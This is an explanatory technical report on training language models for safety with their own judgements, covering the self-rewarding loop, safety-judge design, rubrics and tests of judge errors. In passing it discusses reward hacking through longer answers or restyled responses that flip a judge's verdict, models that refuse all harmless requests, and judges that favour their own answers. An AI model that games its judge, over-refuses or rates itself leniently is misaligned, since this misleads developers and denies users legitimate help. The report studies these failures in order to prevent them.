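# Training a language model for safety on its own judgements over successive rounds

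## The self-rewarding training loop and the safety claim made for it

In self-rewarding training, a language model answers a set of requests and scores its own answers, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model then goes through the same process. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* in January 2024, aiming to make a model follow instructions better. They ran no safety tests, but in their discussion of limitations they suggested that the same loop might make a model safer over time, with later versions catching dangerous cases that earlier versions miss.

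If the suggestion is right, developers could make models safer with much less human labelling of harmful text. If it is wrong, a model could train itself to give harmful answers that it does not detect as harmful, while its own scores keep rising.

### Judges, reward models and preference pairs

Developers usually start with a model that has learned to continue text, then teach it to answer requests by training it on example answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They often train it next on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of two responses to the same request, one marked better and the other worse.

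The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the policy (the model in its role of answering requests) so that its responses score higher. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the policy on the pairs directly. It compares the model in training with a reference copy that does not change, usually the model as it stood before DPO began. For each response, divide the probability that the model in training gives to it by its probability under the reference copy, and take the logarithm. Call the result *h_w* for the better response of a pair and *h_l* for the worse one. Training reduces this quantity:

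$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference copy. The loss shrinks as the response labelled better gains probability relative to the other, and pairs that the model currently orders wrongly have more influence on the update. The formula does not depend on who labelled the pair or whether the label is correct, so a model that supplies its own labels is also trained on its labelling mistakes.

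A judge is any language model or classifier that scores or labels responses, and a safety judge does so for harmfulness. A reward model is one kind of judge. In the self-rewarding loop the judge is an ordinary language model with written marking instructions, and it is the same model that wrote the answers. (The name sometimes covers a different procedure. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical treatment, the reward is simply the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. Guarantees for that kind of reward do not automatically extend to written verdicts about harm.)

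### Earlier safety scorers

AI feedback on harm is older than the self-rewarding loop. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 short principles and gave a language model pairs of responses to harmful requests. For each pair, the model chose the less harmful response under one randomly drawn principle. The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture, and trained the policy against that preference model.

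That preference model stayed the same while the policy changed. Bai and colleagues suggested updating it with new AI feedback to keep up with the policy's changing responses, but left this to future work. They also saw that with too much training against a fixed preference model, some models became overly harsh or added the same stock reassurance to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

Meta used human labels to train a separate safety scorer for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, and a single reward model may struggle with both, so the developers trained one for each. During reinforcement learning, the safety score took priority when the developers had tagged a request as risky or when the score fell below 0.15. On Meta's own safety test set, this threshold caught 55% of the unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses below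 it were unsafe. The scorer therefore missed 45% of the unsafe responses, judging them safe, and 11% of the responses it flagged were false alarms, meaning safe responses judged harmful.

Its accuracy also depended heavily on how close the comparison was. It agreed with the human choice in 94.3% of cases where annotators had rated one response significantly better, but in 55.3%, not far above chance, where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

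The Llama 2 scorers were fixed only within a run of reinforcement learning. Between successive versions of the chat model, Meta retrained them on new human comparisons, which it collected weekly. It did this because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model learned from. This is a good argument for a judge that changes along with the policy. But Meta kept its scorers accurate with a steady supply of new human labels. The self-rewarding loop has no such supply after the start, so its judge may not stay accurate.

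### How the loop runs

Yuan and colleagues objected to the frozen reward model because the human preference data used to train it limit its quality, and because it cannot improve while the policy does. They used one model as both policy and judge, so that training the policy would also change the judge.

The researchers started with Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two small sets of seed data. One set contained 3,200 human-written requests and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and the other taught the model to judge responses. Open Assistant includes several human-ranked responses for many of its requests, but no written assessments, so a version of the model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers produced a short justification and a score for each response. The researchers kept these judgements only where the order of the scores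 agreed with the human ranking. They also discarded some of the examples with a score of 4 because there were so many of them. That left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing. They then used supervised fine-tuning on both sets to produce M1, the first model in the series.

From there each round has the same steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests after reading eight examples. This model does not change between rounds.
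2. The model in training writes four different responses to each request.
3. The same model marks every response out of 5, with a brief justification. Marks vary from one attempt to the next, so it marks each response three times and the researchers take the average.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the better half of a preference pair and the lowest-scoring response the worse half. If the two scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
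5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model takes over for the next round.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2 produced 6,942 pairs for training M3. The researchers count three iterations, but M1 comes from supervised training on the seed data. Only two rounds of training used the model's own verdicts, and no model was trained on M3's verdicts.

The loop also relied on outside help. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the requests, had been trained by Meta using a large amount of human labelling. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare saved versions of the model on 253 validation requests and decide when to stop training. Both choices are sensible for an experiment, but the results do not show what happens when a model trains without such help.

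In one further experiment, the researchers left out the 1,630 judging examples. The model could not always keep to the scoring format, and its scores mostly settled at 4. The two rounds then yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting models performed far worse. In another experiment, the researchers dropped the worse responses and fine-tuned on 11,254 responses with a perfect score, which brought no improvement over the baseline (29% wins against 30%). The loop learns from contrast between responses, so a judge that gives them all the same score provides no training signal. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later described a fading preference signal as a critical limitation of the standard loop.

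The method worked on its intended task. The win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The average length of the answers also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. Judges tend to give longer answers better marks, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They list as an open question whether their loop permits reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. The later models also did better in a blind comparison on 50 requests, but this check was small, used the researchers themselves as raters, and did not separate quality from length.

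### How much the judge improved

The safety suggestion is based on a different result, about how well the models judge responses. The researchers compared each model's marks with human rankings held out of training, which covered an average of 2.85 responses per request. The baseline in the table is the model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers alone.

| Agreement with human rankings | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
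|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Responses with a perfect 5 that people also ranked highest | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Requests with the whole ranking exactly right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

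The researchers emphasise pairwise accuracy, shown in the top row. It rose by 16.6 percentage points in all, and 13.6 of those came between the baseline and M1, before the model had trained on any of its own judgements. That part of the gain is due to the judging examples filtered through human rankings. The two self-judged rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points. With a test set of 541 examples, chance alone could shift an accuracy near 80% by a point or two, so these two gains are encouraging but not conclusive.

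The self-judged rounds look better on the two rank correlations. Spearman's correlation rose by 0.026 with the human-derived examples and by another 0.070 over the next two rounds, though it was still modest at the end. In the last round, the share of exactly correct rankings did not change. Of the responses given full marks, the share that people had also ranked highest was 1.1 points lower for M3 than for M2. This drop is small and may be noise, but it deserves attention because the loop uses the highest-scoring response as its model of a good answer, and this metric comes closest to checking that choice.

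The wording of the marking instructions mattered more than any of the training. The baseline model's pairwise accuracy was 26.6% with instructions from earlier work, which described five grades of quality, and 65.1% with the instructions the researchers adopted, which told the model to add up points.

The model's judging improved during the self-judged rounds even though the new training data contained requests and answers, with almost nothing that resembled a judging task. Yuan and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. They also found smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning, and concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. This could help a safety judge that knows enough to recognise a harm but applies the knowledge carelessly, though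 it would help little where the model does not know that a particular chemical mixture or piece of financial advice is dangerous.

### The safety suggestion

Yuan and colleagues propose using the judging step "to evaluate for safety specifically". Since judging improved over the rounds, they suggest safety could improve too, and later rounds might "catch and mitigate more challenging safety situations that earlier iterations cannot". They say only that this "could potentially" happen. The argument depends on better judging leading to better judging of safety, and on that making the model safer. Only the improvement in judging has data behind it, and those data come from two self-judged rounds in a single setting. Taking the argument further would first require showing that the improvement recurs with other models and continues over more rounds.

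The safety claim assumes that skill at judging quality transfers to judging harm. Some indirect support comes from Bai and colleagues, who tested language models on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. More capable models picked the better response more often, and step-by-step reasoning helped further. But these models differed in size, and a larger model has learned more from its original training data than a smaller one, whereas a round of DPO on a model's own answers adds no new facts about harm. A direct test would have the judge from every round assess the same responses, compare its verdicts with harm labels from independent people, and count misses and false alarms separately. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it can rise through fewer false alarms while the judge keeps missing the same dangerous answers.

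A better safety judge makes the policy safer only if the four responses to a request differ in how harmful they are. If all four are harmful and the judge scores them equally, the pair is dropped and the policy learns nothing from that request. If all four are refusals, there is no harmful answer to train against. The outcome also has to be measured outside the loop. Two possible measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial requests that draw a harmful response, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Without the second, a model that refused everything would look like a success. If the model's own safety scores improved from round to round while independent reviewers found as much harm as before, that would count heavily against the suggestion.

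The claim about more challenging situations needs further evidence from hard cases, meaning requests or responses whose harm an earlier judge missed but independent reviewers have labelled. A later judge would have to catch a fair number of these while still catching the cases the earlier judge caught. A higher average score would not be enough, because the gain could come entirely from easy items.

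A more basic obstacle is that the judge that improved in the experiment was not a safety judge. Its instructions tell it to give a response up to five points. The first three are for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, and answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth is for a clear, comprehensive and well-organised answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for expert knowledge and a close fit to what the user asked. None of these criteria concerns harm, although elsewhere the researchers describe a good response as "helpful (and harmless)". Clear, complete and expert instructions for something dangerous would meet all five, while a refusal would be unlikely to earn more than one point.

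The model might still have given dangerous answers lower scores because of its earlier training, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure this. The Llama 2 scorers show how far judgements of helpfulness and safety can differ. Meta's helpfulness model gave 0.98 to an explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, while its safety model gave the same text 0.21. A refusal to help cheat customers by selling them cars that do not run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. *Llama 2* presents these as examples chosen to illustrate the conflict, so they do not indicate how common it is.

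When a request is harmful, a loop using the original five criteria would tend to prefer the fullest answer to a refusal, and DPO training on that pair would then make the harmful answer more likely. Bai and colleagues observed something similar with human labels, when a model they trained only for helpfulness became more harmful as training went on. A model could therefore improve on the original criteria while becoming less safe, so a safety version of the loop needs its own scoring instructions. *STAIR* (2025) based its self-rating template on Yuan and colleagues' template and added a safe or unsafe label. *SDGO* (2025) later based its whole reward on the model's judgements of whether a request and its response are harmful.

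## Writing a safety judge

Before a model can train on its own verdicts about harm, someone has to write instructions for judging. The writer must decide what the judge reads, what form its verdict takes, whether it uses a written safety policy, whether it reasons before giving a verdict, and how many times it judges each response.

### What the judge reads

A judge can read the request, the response or both. Judging only the request takes little compute and lets a system stop a harmful request before answering it. In the self-rewarding loop it would achieve little on its own, since every response to a request would get the same mark. A judge that reads only the response can't always tell whether it is appropriate, because the same refusal may be right for one request and wrong for another, and a list of dangerous chemicals can be a warning or part of a recipe. A judge that has to catch over-refusal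 therefore needs both texts.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) uses separate prompts for two tasks. In the first, the judge sorts requests into safe, dual-use (with both harmless and harmful uses) and unsafe. In the second, the judge reads a request and its response and answers six yes/no questions: whether the response refuses, is safe, is helpful, explains its decision, gives warnings, and takes account of cultural cues in the request.

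The study tested both prompts on six language models. On 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms, every model rated fewer than 10% of the requests safe. On 300 requests about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share rated safe ranged from 13% for Gemma, which classed most of them as dual-use, to 81% for Llama. The judges also disagreed about the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The study has no human labels to show which judge was right. The judges appear to disagree about a point of policy, which a developer would have to decide in writing.

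### The form of the verdict

A yes/no label is the easiest verdict to check, because developers can count misses and false alarms directly. But during training, all four responses to a request will often get the same label, and a tie produces no preference pair. A graded score separates responses more finely, provided the model uses the whole scale.

A judge can also compare two responses and name the better one. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) say in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that comparison works especially well when the differences are subtle. But it always produces a winner, even when both responses are harmful, and DPO would then train the model to favour the less harmful one. Comparing every pair also takes more judgements than scoring each response, with six pairs for four responses and 120 for sixteen. Scores and comparisons do not always agree. A model may give one response 5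 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

A judge can produce a graded score by combining the answers to many narrow questions. In the OpenAI study *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) observed that language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow, such as whether a response contains an apology, than when they rate a response against a whole policy. The researchers therefore combined many yes/no answers into one score. The score can also come from the judge's probabilities. If a judge gives the word "safe" a probability of 0.6 for one response and 0.95 for another, the label is the same but the scores differ. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built their safety scorer this way in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*.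 They argue that models trained only to output labels tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1, which provide the policy with little information about how to improve.

### Policy, reasoning and repeated judgements

In the simplest prompt, developers ask the model whether a text is safe without defining "safe". Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, took this approach in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. Developers don't have to draft a policy, but reviewers then have no agreed standard for checking a disputed verdict. If the prompt includes a written policy, developers can inspect the standard and change it without retraining the judge, although the change has little effect on some judges.

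A policy should also specify what is allowed. The Configurable Safety Reward Model, a scorer built by Jiang and colleagues, takes a written policy as input along with each conversation. When the policy contained a rule against a type of content, the model flagged 84.3% of the responses that broke it. Deleting the rule lowered that rate by only 12.5 percentage points, whereas replacing the rule with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. When the policy didn't cover a type of content, the model evidently still applied a general notion of harm.

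The evidence on whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict is mixed. Tan and colleagues had their judge reason briefly first, citing earlier findings that this makes judges more reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning gave limited benefit on most safety datasets, which seldom require step-by-step logic. They compared the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-Thinking with their own scorer, which does not reason, using F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one figure. On BeaverTails, a standard set of labelled conversations, the reasoning model scored 0.931 and their scorer 0.911. On CoSApien, which has unusual custom policies, the reasoning model scored 0.822 and their scorer 0.946. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Written reasons also help a person find which part of the policy a judge misread.

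Averaging repeated judgements reduces random variation and turns a yes/no label into a rough scale. For example, three "safe" verdicts out of five give a score of 0.6. Yuan and colleagues averaged three judgements per response, and Tan and colleagues used five. Averaging does not correct an error that the judge makes every time. If a model has not learned that a mixture is poisonous, it will miss the danger all five times. Li and colleagues point out that using several different models may cover more of these gaps, but this costs more to run and requires a way to settle disagreements.

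### How much the wording matters

Yuan and colleagues compared two marking prompts, both with five-point scales. The prompt that adds up points gave 65.1% pairwise accuracy, while the multiple-choice prompt gave 26.6%. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the human rankings was 0.25 with the first prompt and −0.18 with the second, so the multiple-choice scores tended slightly to be higher for responses that humans ranked lower. The researchers think the multiple-choice prompt did worse because the model could not easily break it into smaller questions.

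Those two prompts differ in content as well as phrasing. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, isolated the effect of phrasing much better, and did so for safety. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and the other half told it to assess the response as a whole. Within each half, half the prompts described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three differently worded versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used all 12 prompts to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests.

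For one of the six, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Rewording alone, with the prompt's structure and its description of the judge held constant, moved the share by up to 20.1 points. Changing the structure or the description mattered much less. Claim-by-claim prompts averaged 10.7% harmful and whole-response prompts 13.6%, while describing the judge as an expert lowered the average from 12.9% to 11.4%.

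Most of the instability was in copyright requests, where verdicts moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. The prompt's wording seems to matter most where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which prompt was most accurate. Anyone using such a judge for training would need labelled examples to choose between wordings that look equivalent.

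### Where the judge's training examples come from

A developer can also train the judge, which requires examples with known verdicts. People can supply these directly, or a model can write judgements and the developer can keep those that agree with people's rankings, as in the self-rewarding experiment. The developer can also produce responses with known faults. For a request that should be refused, Mu and colleagues had a model write one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content, so they knew the correct order in advance. They checked automatically that each response had the intended features. They had people label only 518 responses, which they used to refine the grader's prompts.

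Jiang and colleagues varied the policy for the same conversation. A language model wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each safety rule, and the scorer learned to give the same response a different safety score under each version. The generated rules did not always turn out as intended, so the researchers kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter rule flagged more than 95% of what the lenient one flagged. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found 85 in the intended order.

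The FAIR judge got its labels from a larger model. Tan and colleagues started with passages from RedPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. Llama 3.3 70B judged each passage safe or unsafe eight times, and the researchers kept only the passages on which all eight verdicts agreed. This left 3,192 examples for training and 512 for validation. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninth the size, using the same short prompt to read the text, reason briefly, and give a yes/no decision. The safety prompt contained only the passage to be judged, not the text before it.

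Training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. For each passage, the judge wrote 16 judgements. Each received a reward of 1 if its decision matched the label and 0 otherwise, and training favoured those that beat the group's average. If 12 of the 16 were correct, the average would be 0.75, so the correct ones would be 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below. When all 16 decisions agreed, their rewards were equal, so the passage provided no training signal. The reward depended only on the final decision, so nobody had to write model answers for the reasoning.

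The judge started close to chance. After about 100 of the 500 training steps, its average reward on safety levelled off at 0.94, meaning it agreed with the larger model's label on about 94% of validation passages. The judge was learning to compare the quality of two passages at the same time, and its reward on that task kept rising until the end of training. It later scored text during another model's training.

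The 94% covers only passages on which the larger model's eight verdicts agreed. If that model calls a passage unsafe 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, all eight verdicts agree with a probability of 43%. At 80% the figure is 17%, and for a passage on which the model is evenly divided it is below 1%. The filter therefore removes most of the disputed passages, which are likely to be the hard ones, from both training and validation. It also keeps any passage that the larger model gets wrong all eight times, such as a harmful text labelled "safe", and the smaller judge is then rewarded for repeating the mistake. Requiring agreement is an easy way to remove random errors, but finding consistent ones takes independent human review, and the disputed passages would be a good place to start.

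### Combining safety with helpfulness

A judge that scores only harm gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. In Mu and colleagues' first training run on human-labelled safety data, the model refused every harmless request in the test and got a perfect safety score. This happened because only a third of the harmless requests in the comparison data came with an example of a bad response, such as a needless refusal, so refusals were favoured about three times as often as they were penalised in the reward model's training data.

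Their alternative, rule-based rewards, begins by deciding what kind of response a request calls for: a plain refusal, a gentler refusal for someone at risk of self-harm, or a full answer. Rules for each kind then rank the possible responses. When a refusal is required, for example, a short one without judgemental language ranks above a judgemental one, and any response with forbidden content comes last. A separate language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each yes/no statement about the response is true. The total reward for response *c* to request *p* is

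$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{help}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here *R*<sub>help</sub> is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, most of the *φ* terms are the grader's probabilities, and each *w* is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, a better response beat a worse one by at least one point in total reward. They fitted the weights to the total to keep a very high helpfulness score from outweighing a safety penalty.

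The researchers then compared three models. They rated the responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. F1 here combines the two percentages in the table.

| Training | Free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and corrected human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
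| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had the best balance, but they led the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, by just 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 on each score. On a harder test of 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2% for rule-based rewards and 98.8% for human safety data. So the rules prevented many needless refusals but made responses somewhat less safe than human safety data did. They also relied on a strong grader, which a small model judging itself would not have. The largest grader classified the statements with 93.6% accuracy, and the smallest with 43.8%.

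Jiang and colleagues multiplied the safety score from their Configurable Safety Reward Model, described in a June 2026 paper, by a separate helpfulness score. The product is low for both unhelpful refusals and helpful but unsafe answers. They trained a Mistral model with each of several safety scorers, and theirs gave the best combined result in all five settings they reported. Under REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method, their scorer produced a more helpful but less safe model than an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B used as the scorer. In the setting of a publisher in the Arab world, safety was 0.766 against 0.916, and helpfulness was 4.750 against 3.800. The other four settings showed the same trade-off. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the additional unsafe responses are, which the product does not measure.

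The researchers say that models trained with other scorers drift towards refusal because those scorers are poorly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 does not correspond to an 80% chance that a response is safe. Poor calibration can only be part of the explanation, because Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 8B had the same calibration error on CoSApien, 0.169, yet training with Llama Guard 3 produced a considerably more helpful model. Llama 3.1 8B also tended to label too many responses unsafe, which would directly push a model towards refusal.

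Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not guarantee that a refusal scores higher when it should. With Meta's Llama 2 scorers, the Ponzi scheme explanation gets 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, a product of 0.21. The refusal to help sell broken cars gets 0.20 and 0.95, a product of 0.19. These responses answered different requests, but they show how a helpfulness score that penalises every refusal can cancel out the safety score. Rule-based rewards avoid this by first deciding whether the request should be answered.

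### An example rubric

The example rubric below is based on the same idea. Its policy forbids specific, usable help with injuring someone and explicitly allows safety warnings, first aid and news. The judge reads the request and decides whether the policy allows an answer, then finds the row that describes the response. If several rows fit, it gives the lowest of their scores.

| Response | Answer allowed | Answer forbidden |
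|---|---|---|
| Contains forbidden help | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the request or makes no sense | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses and criticises the user | 1 | 3 |
| Refuses briefly and politely | 2 | 4 |
| Answers partly, without forbidden help | 3 | 2 |
| Answers fully and accurately, without forbidden help | 4 | Not possible |

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One response explains that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or acids, and advises leaving the room and letting in fresh air if this happens. The subject is sensitive, but the policy allows warnings, so the response scores 4. A second response politely declines to help with dangerous chemicals and scores 2. A judge that only labelled harm would call both safe, and the loop would discard the pair. With the rubric's scores, the loop keeps the pair and trains the model to prefer the first response.

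If the user had asked how to fill a neighbour's flat with toxic gas, the same refusal would score 4 and the same facts about bleach would score 0. The scores therefore depend mostly on how the judge classifies the request. If it wrongly classifies the cleaning question as forbidden, the refusal outscores the warning and training teaches the model to refuse. In the comparison by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, six judges differed on this decision, with safe ratings ranging from 13% to 81% for requests about regulated advice and automated decisions.

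## Testing the judge before training with it

A judge's mistakes become training data, so developers need to test it first on responses that people have labelled independently. The two basic measures are the miss rate, which is the share of harmful responses the judge passes as safe, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe responses it flags as harmful. Developers need both figures for each type of harm, and for easy and hard cases separately, because an average can hide a type of harm that the judge hardly ever catches. They also need to check that the judge's verdicts change when the policy changes, but not when only the style of a response does.

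### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged responses are harmful, because safe responses far outnumber harmful ones and the judge wrongly flags some of them. If the developers remove everything flagged and run the same judge again, it flags nothing, even though 20 of the remaining 9,330 responses (about 0.2%) are harmful. It would also flag nothing if it had missed 100 harmful responses, so the developers cannot use the judge they trained with to confirm that the result is safe.

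Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This judge is right about 94.9% of the responses, but a judge that passed everything would be right about 98%. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement between the judge and the human labellers, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. In the example these are 0.949 and 0.916, which gives a kappa of about 0.40, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

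If the developers know both error rates, they can estimate what share of the original responses were harmful, though not which ones. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate: (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. This works only while the error rates stay the same, and training may change them.

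To measure misses, people must also read responses that the judge passed. A random 1,000 of the passed responses in the example would contain about two harmful ones, too few to study. A useful test set therefore needs many more harmful responses than ordinary use produces.

The error rates in the example are optimistic for difficult material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests AI systems with adversarial requests, written to get past their safety training. Its ensemble of judges missed 16.4% of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. This was the best balance among the ensembles its developers tried, and they had accepted more false alarms to keep misses low. Responses to adversarial requests are harder for both judges and trained annotators to assess than responses to ordinary requests, especially when the format is unusual. Testing a judge only on ordinary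 requests will therefore overstate its accuracy.

How much judges disagree also depends on the type of harm. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three language models judge 3,000 chatbot messages about mental health, companionship and coaching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of the messages in crisis situations as failures, about three times as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.7%). For the safety of advice, it marked 15.3%, about ten times as many as Gemini (1.5%). These rates alone don't show which judge was right. But a psychologist also rated 173 of the messages, and Gemini's scores for the handling of crises were on average 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's, on a scale from 0 to 5. With only one psychologist, this is a rough indication of how lenient Gemini was.

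### Changing only the style

A judge should assess harm by what a response says or helps someone do, whatever its layout or tone, but judges can confuse style with content. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that a model may format its refusals differently from its full answers, so a judge can reach correct verdicts by reacting to the formatting.

To test for this, developers can rewrite responses without changing their content and run the judge on them again. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) did this in three styles. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones (0.99 or better for each style), but the judges' verdicts shifted, and their performance improved, worsened or was mixed depending on the style. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one sentence that left the content unchanged flipped 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts. One safety classifier in commercial or public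 use was affected and another was immune, so developers can avoid the weakness if they test for it. The study recommends reporting this flip rate next to any safety score.

The direction of the flips also matters for training. If restyling an answer changes the judge's verdict from "harmful" to "safe" more often than the reverse, the policy can raise its score by changing its style without making its answers any less harmful.

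### Changing the policy or the context

Writing a safety policy into the prompt only helps if the judge applies it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this on 13 judges. Ten were general language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically to classify safety. The researchers used 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 194 in English, and 1,000 from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark. On the first two sets, the judges mainly labelled requests as safe or unsafe, but the pattern was similar when they labelled responses.

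Human annotators had recorded each item's type of harm and whether its severity was low, as with neutral information, or high. Under the standard policy, only high-severity content was unsafe. The researchers could use the annotations to work out the correct labels under a different policy without relabelling the items by hand. They tried one policy that allowed any mention of self-harm and forbade any mention of sex, and another that forbade even neutral mentions of five sensitive subjects.

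On the multilingual items, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when more than 15% should have changed. Leaving out the policy made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard policy. The judges had evidently learned something close to that policy in training, so their agreement with human labels did not show that they were using the instructions.

The judges could follow unfamiliar instructions in other circumstances. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified a set of texts about sports and other subjects almost perfectly. When the researchers kept the same rules but removed any mention of safety, replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. The most likely explanation is that they understood the new rules but relied instead on what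 they had already learned about safety.

However, relabelling the categories does not reliably fix the problem. Under the policy that swapped the rules on self-harm and sex, it raised accuracy on the multilingual requests from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter policy, with responses included, it lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%. These figures average the accuracy on safe and unsafe items, so guessing would score 50%.

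Alloula and colleagues also tested whether judges use new information. The 194 English requests contained slang or references to events from after July 2024, when many of the judges' training data ended. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, about half of which depended on regional knowledge, probably because the judges' training data already covered most of the terms. Verdicts changed more often when a request contained rare words, which suggests that context helps mainly when the training data covered little of the subject.

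A judge that keeps its verdict after reading an explanation may have been right the first time, so an unchanged verdict is weaker evidence of a fault than the policy experiment. The study also covers only two realistic policy changes, but its main finding is a serious problem for anyone whose policy differs from the usual one, because training would push the model towards the judge's existing idea of safety. Developers can easily check for this by reversing one rule and counting how many of the affected verdicts change. The scorer that Jiang and colleagues trained on varied policies responded strongly to explicit permission, so training can make a judge more flexible.

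### Judging its own responses

Many studies have found that language models favour their own answers, which could distort the verdicts in a self-rewarding loop. But a model may also score its own answers higher because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compare the judge's scores with reference scores for the same responses.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison. Eight language models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The study compared the models only with one another, so it cannot show which ranking a doctor would have endorsed.

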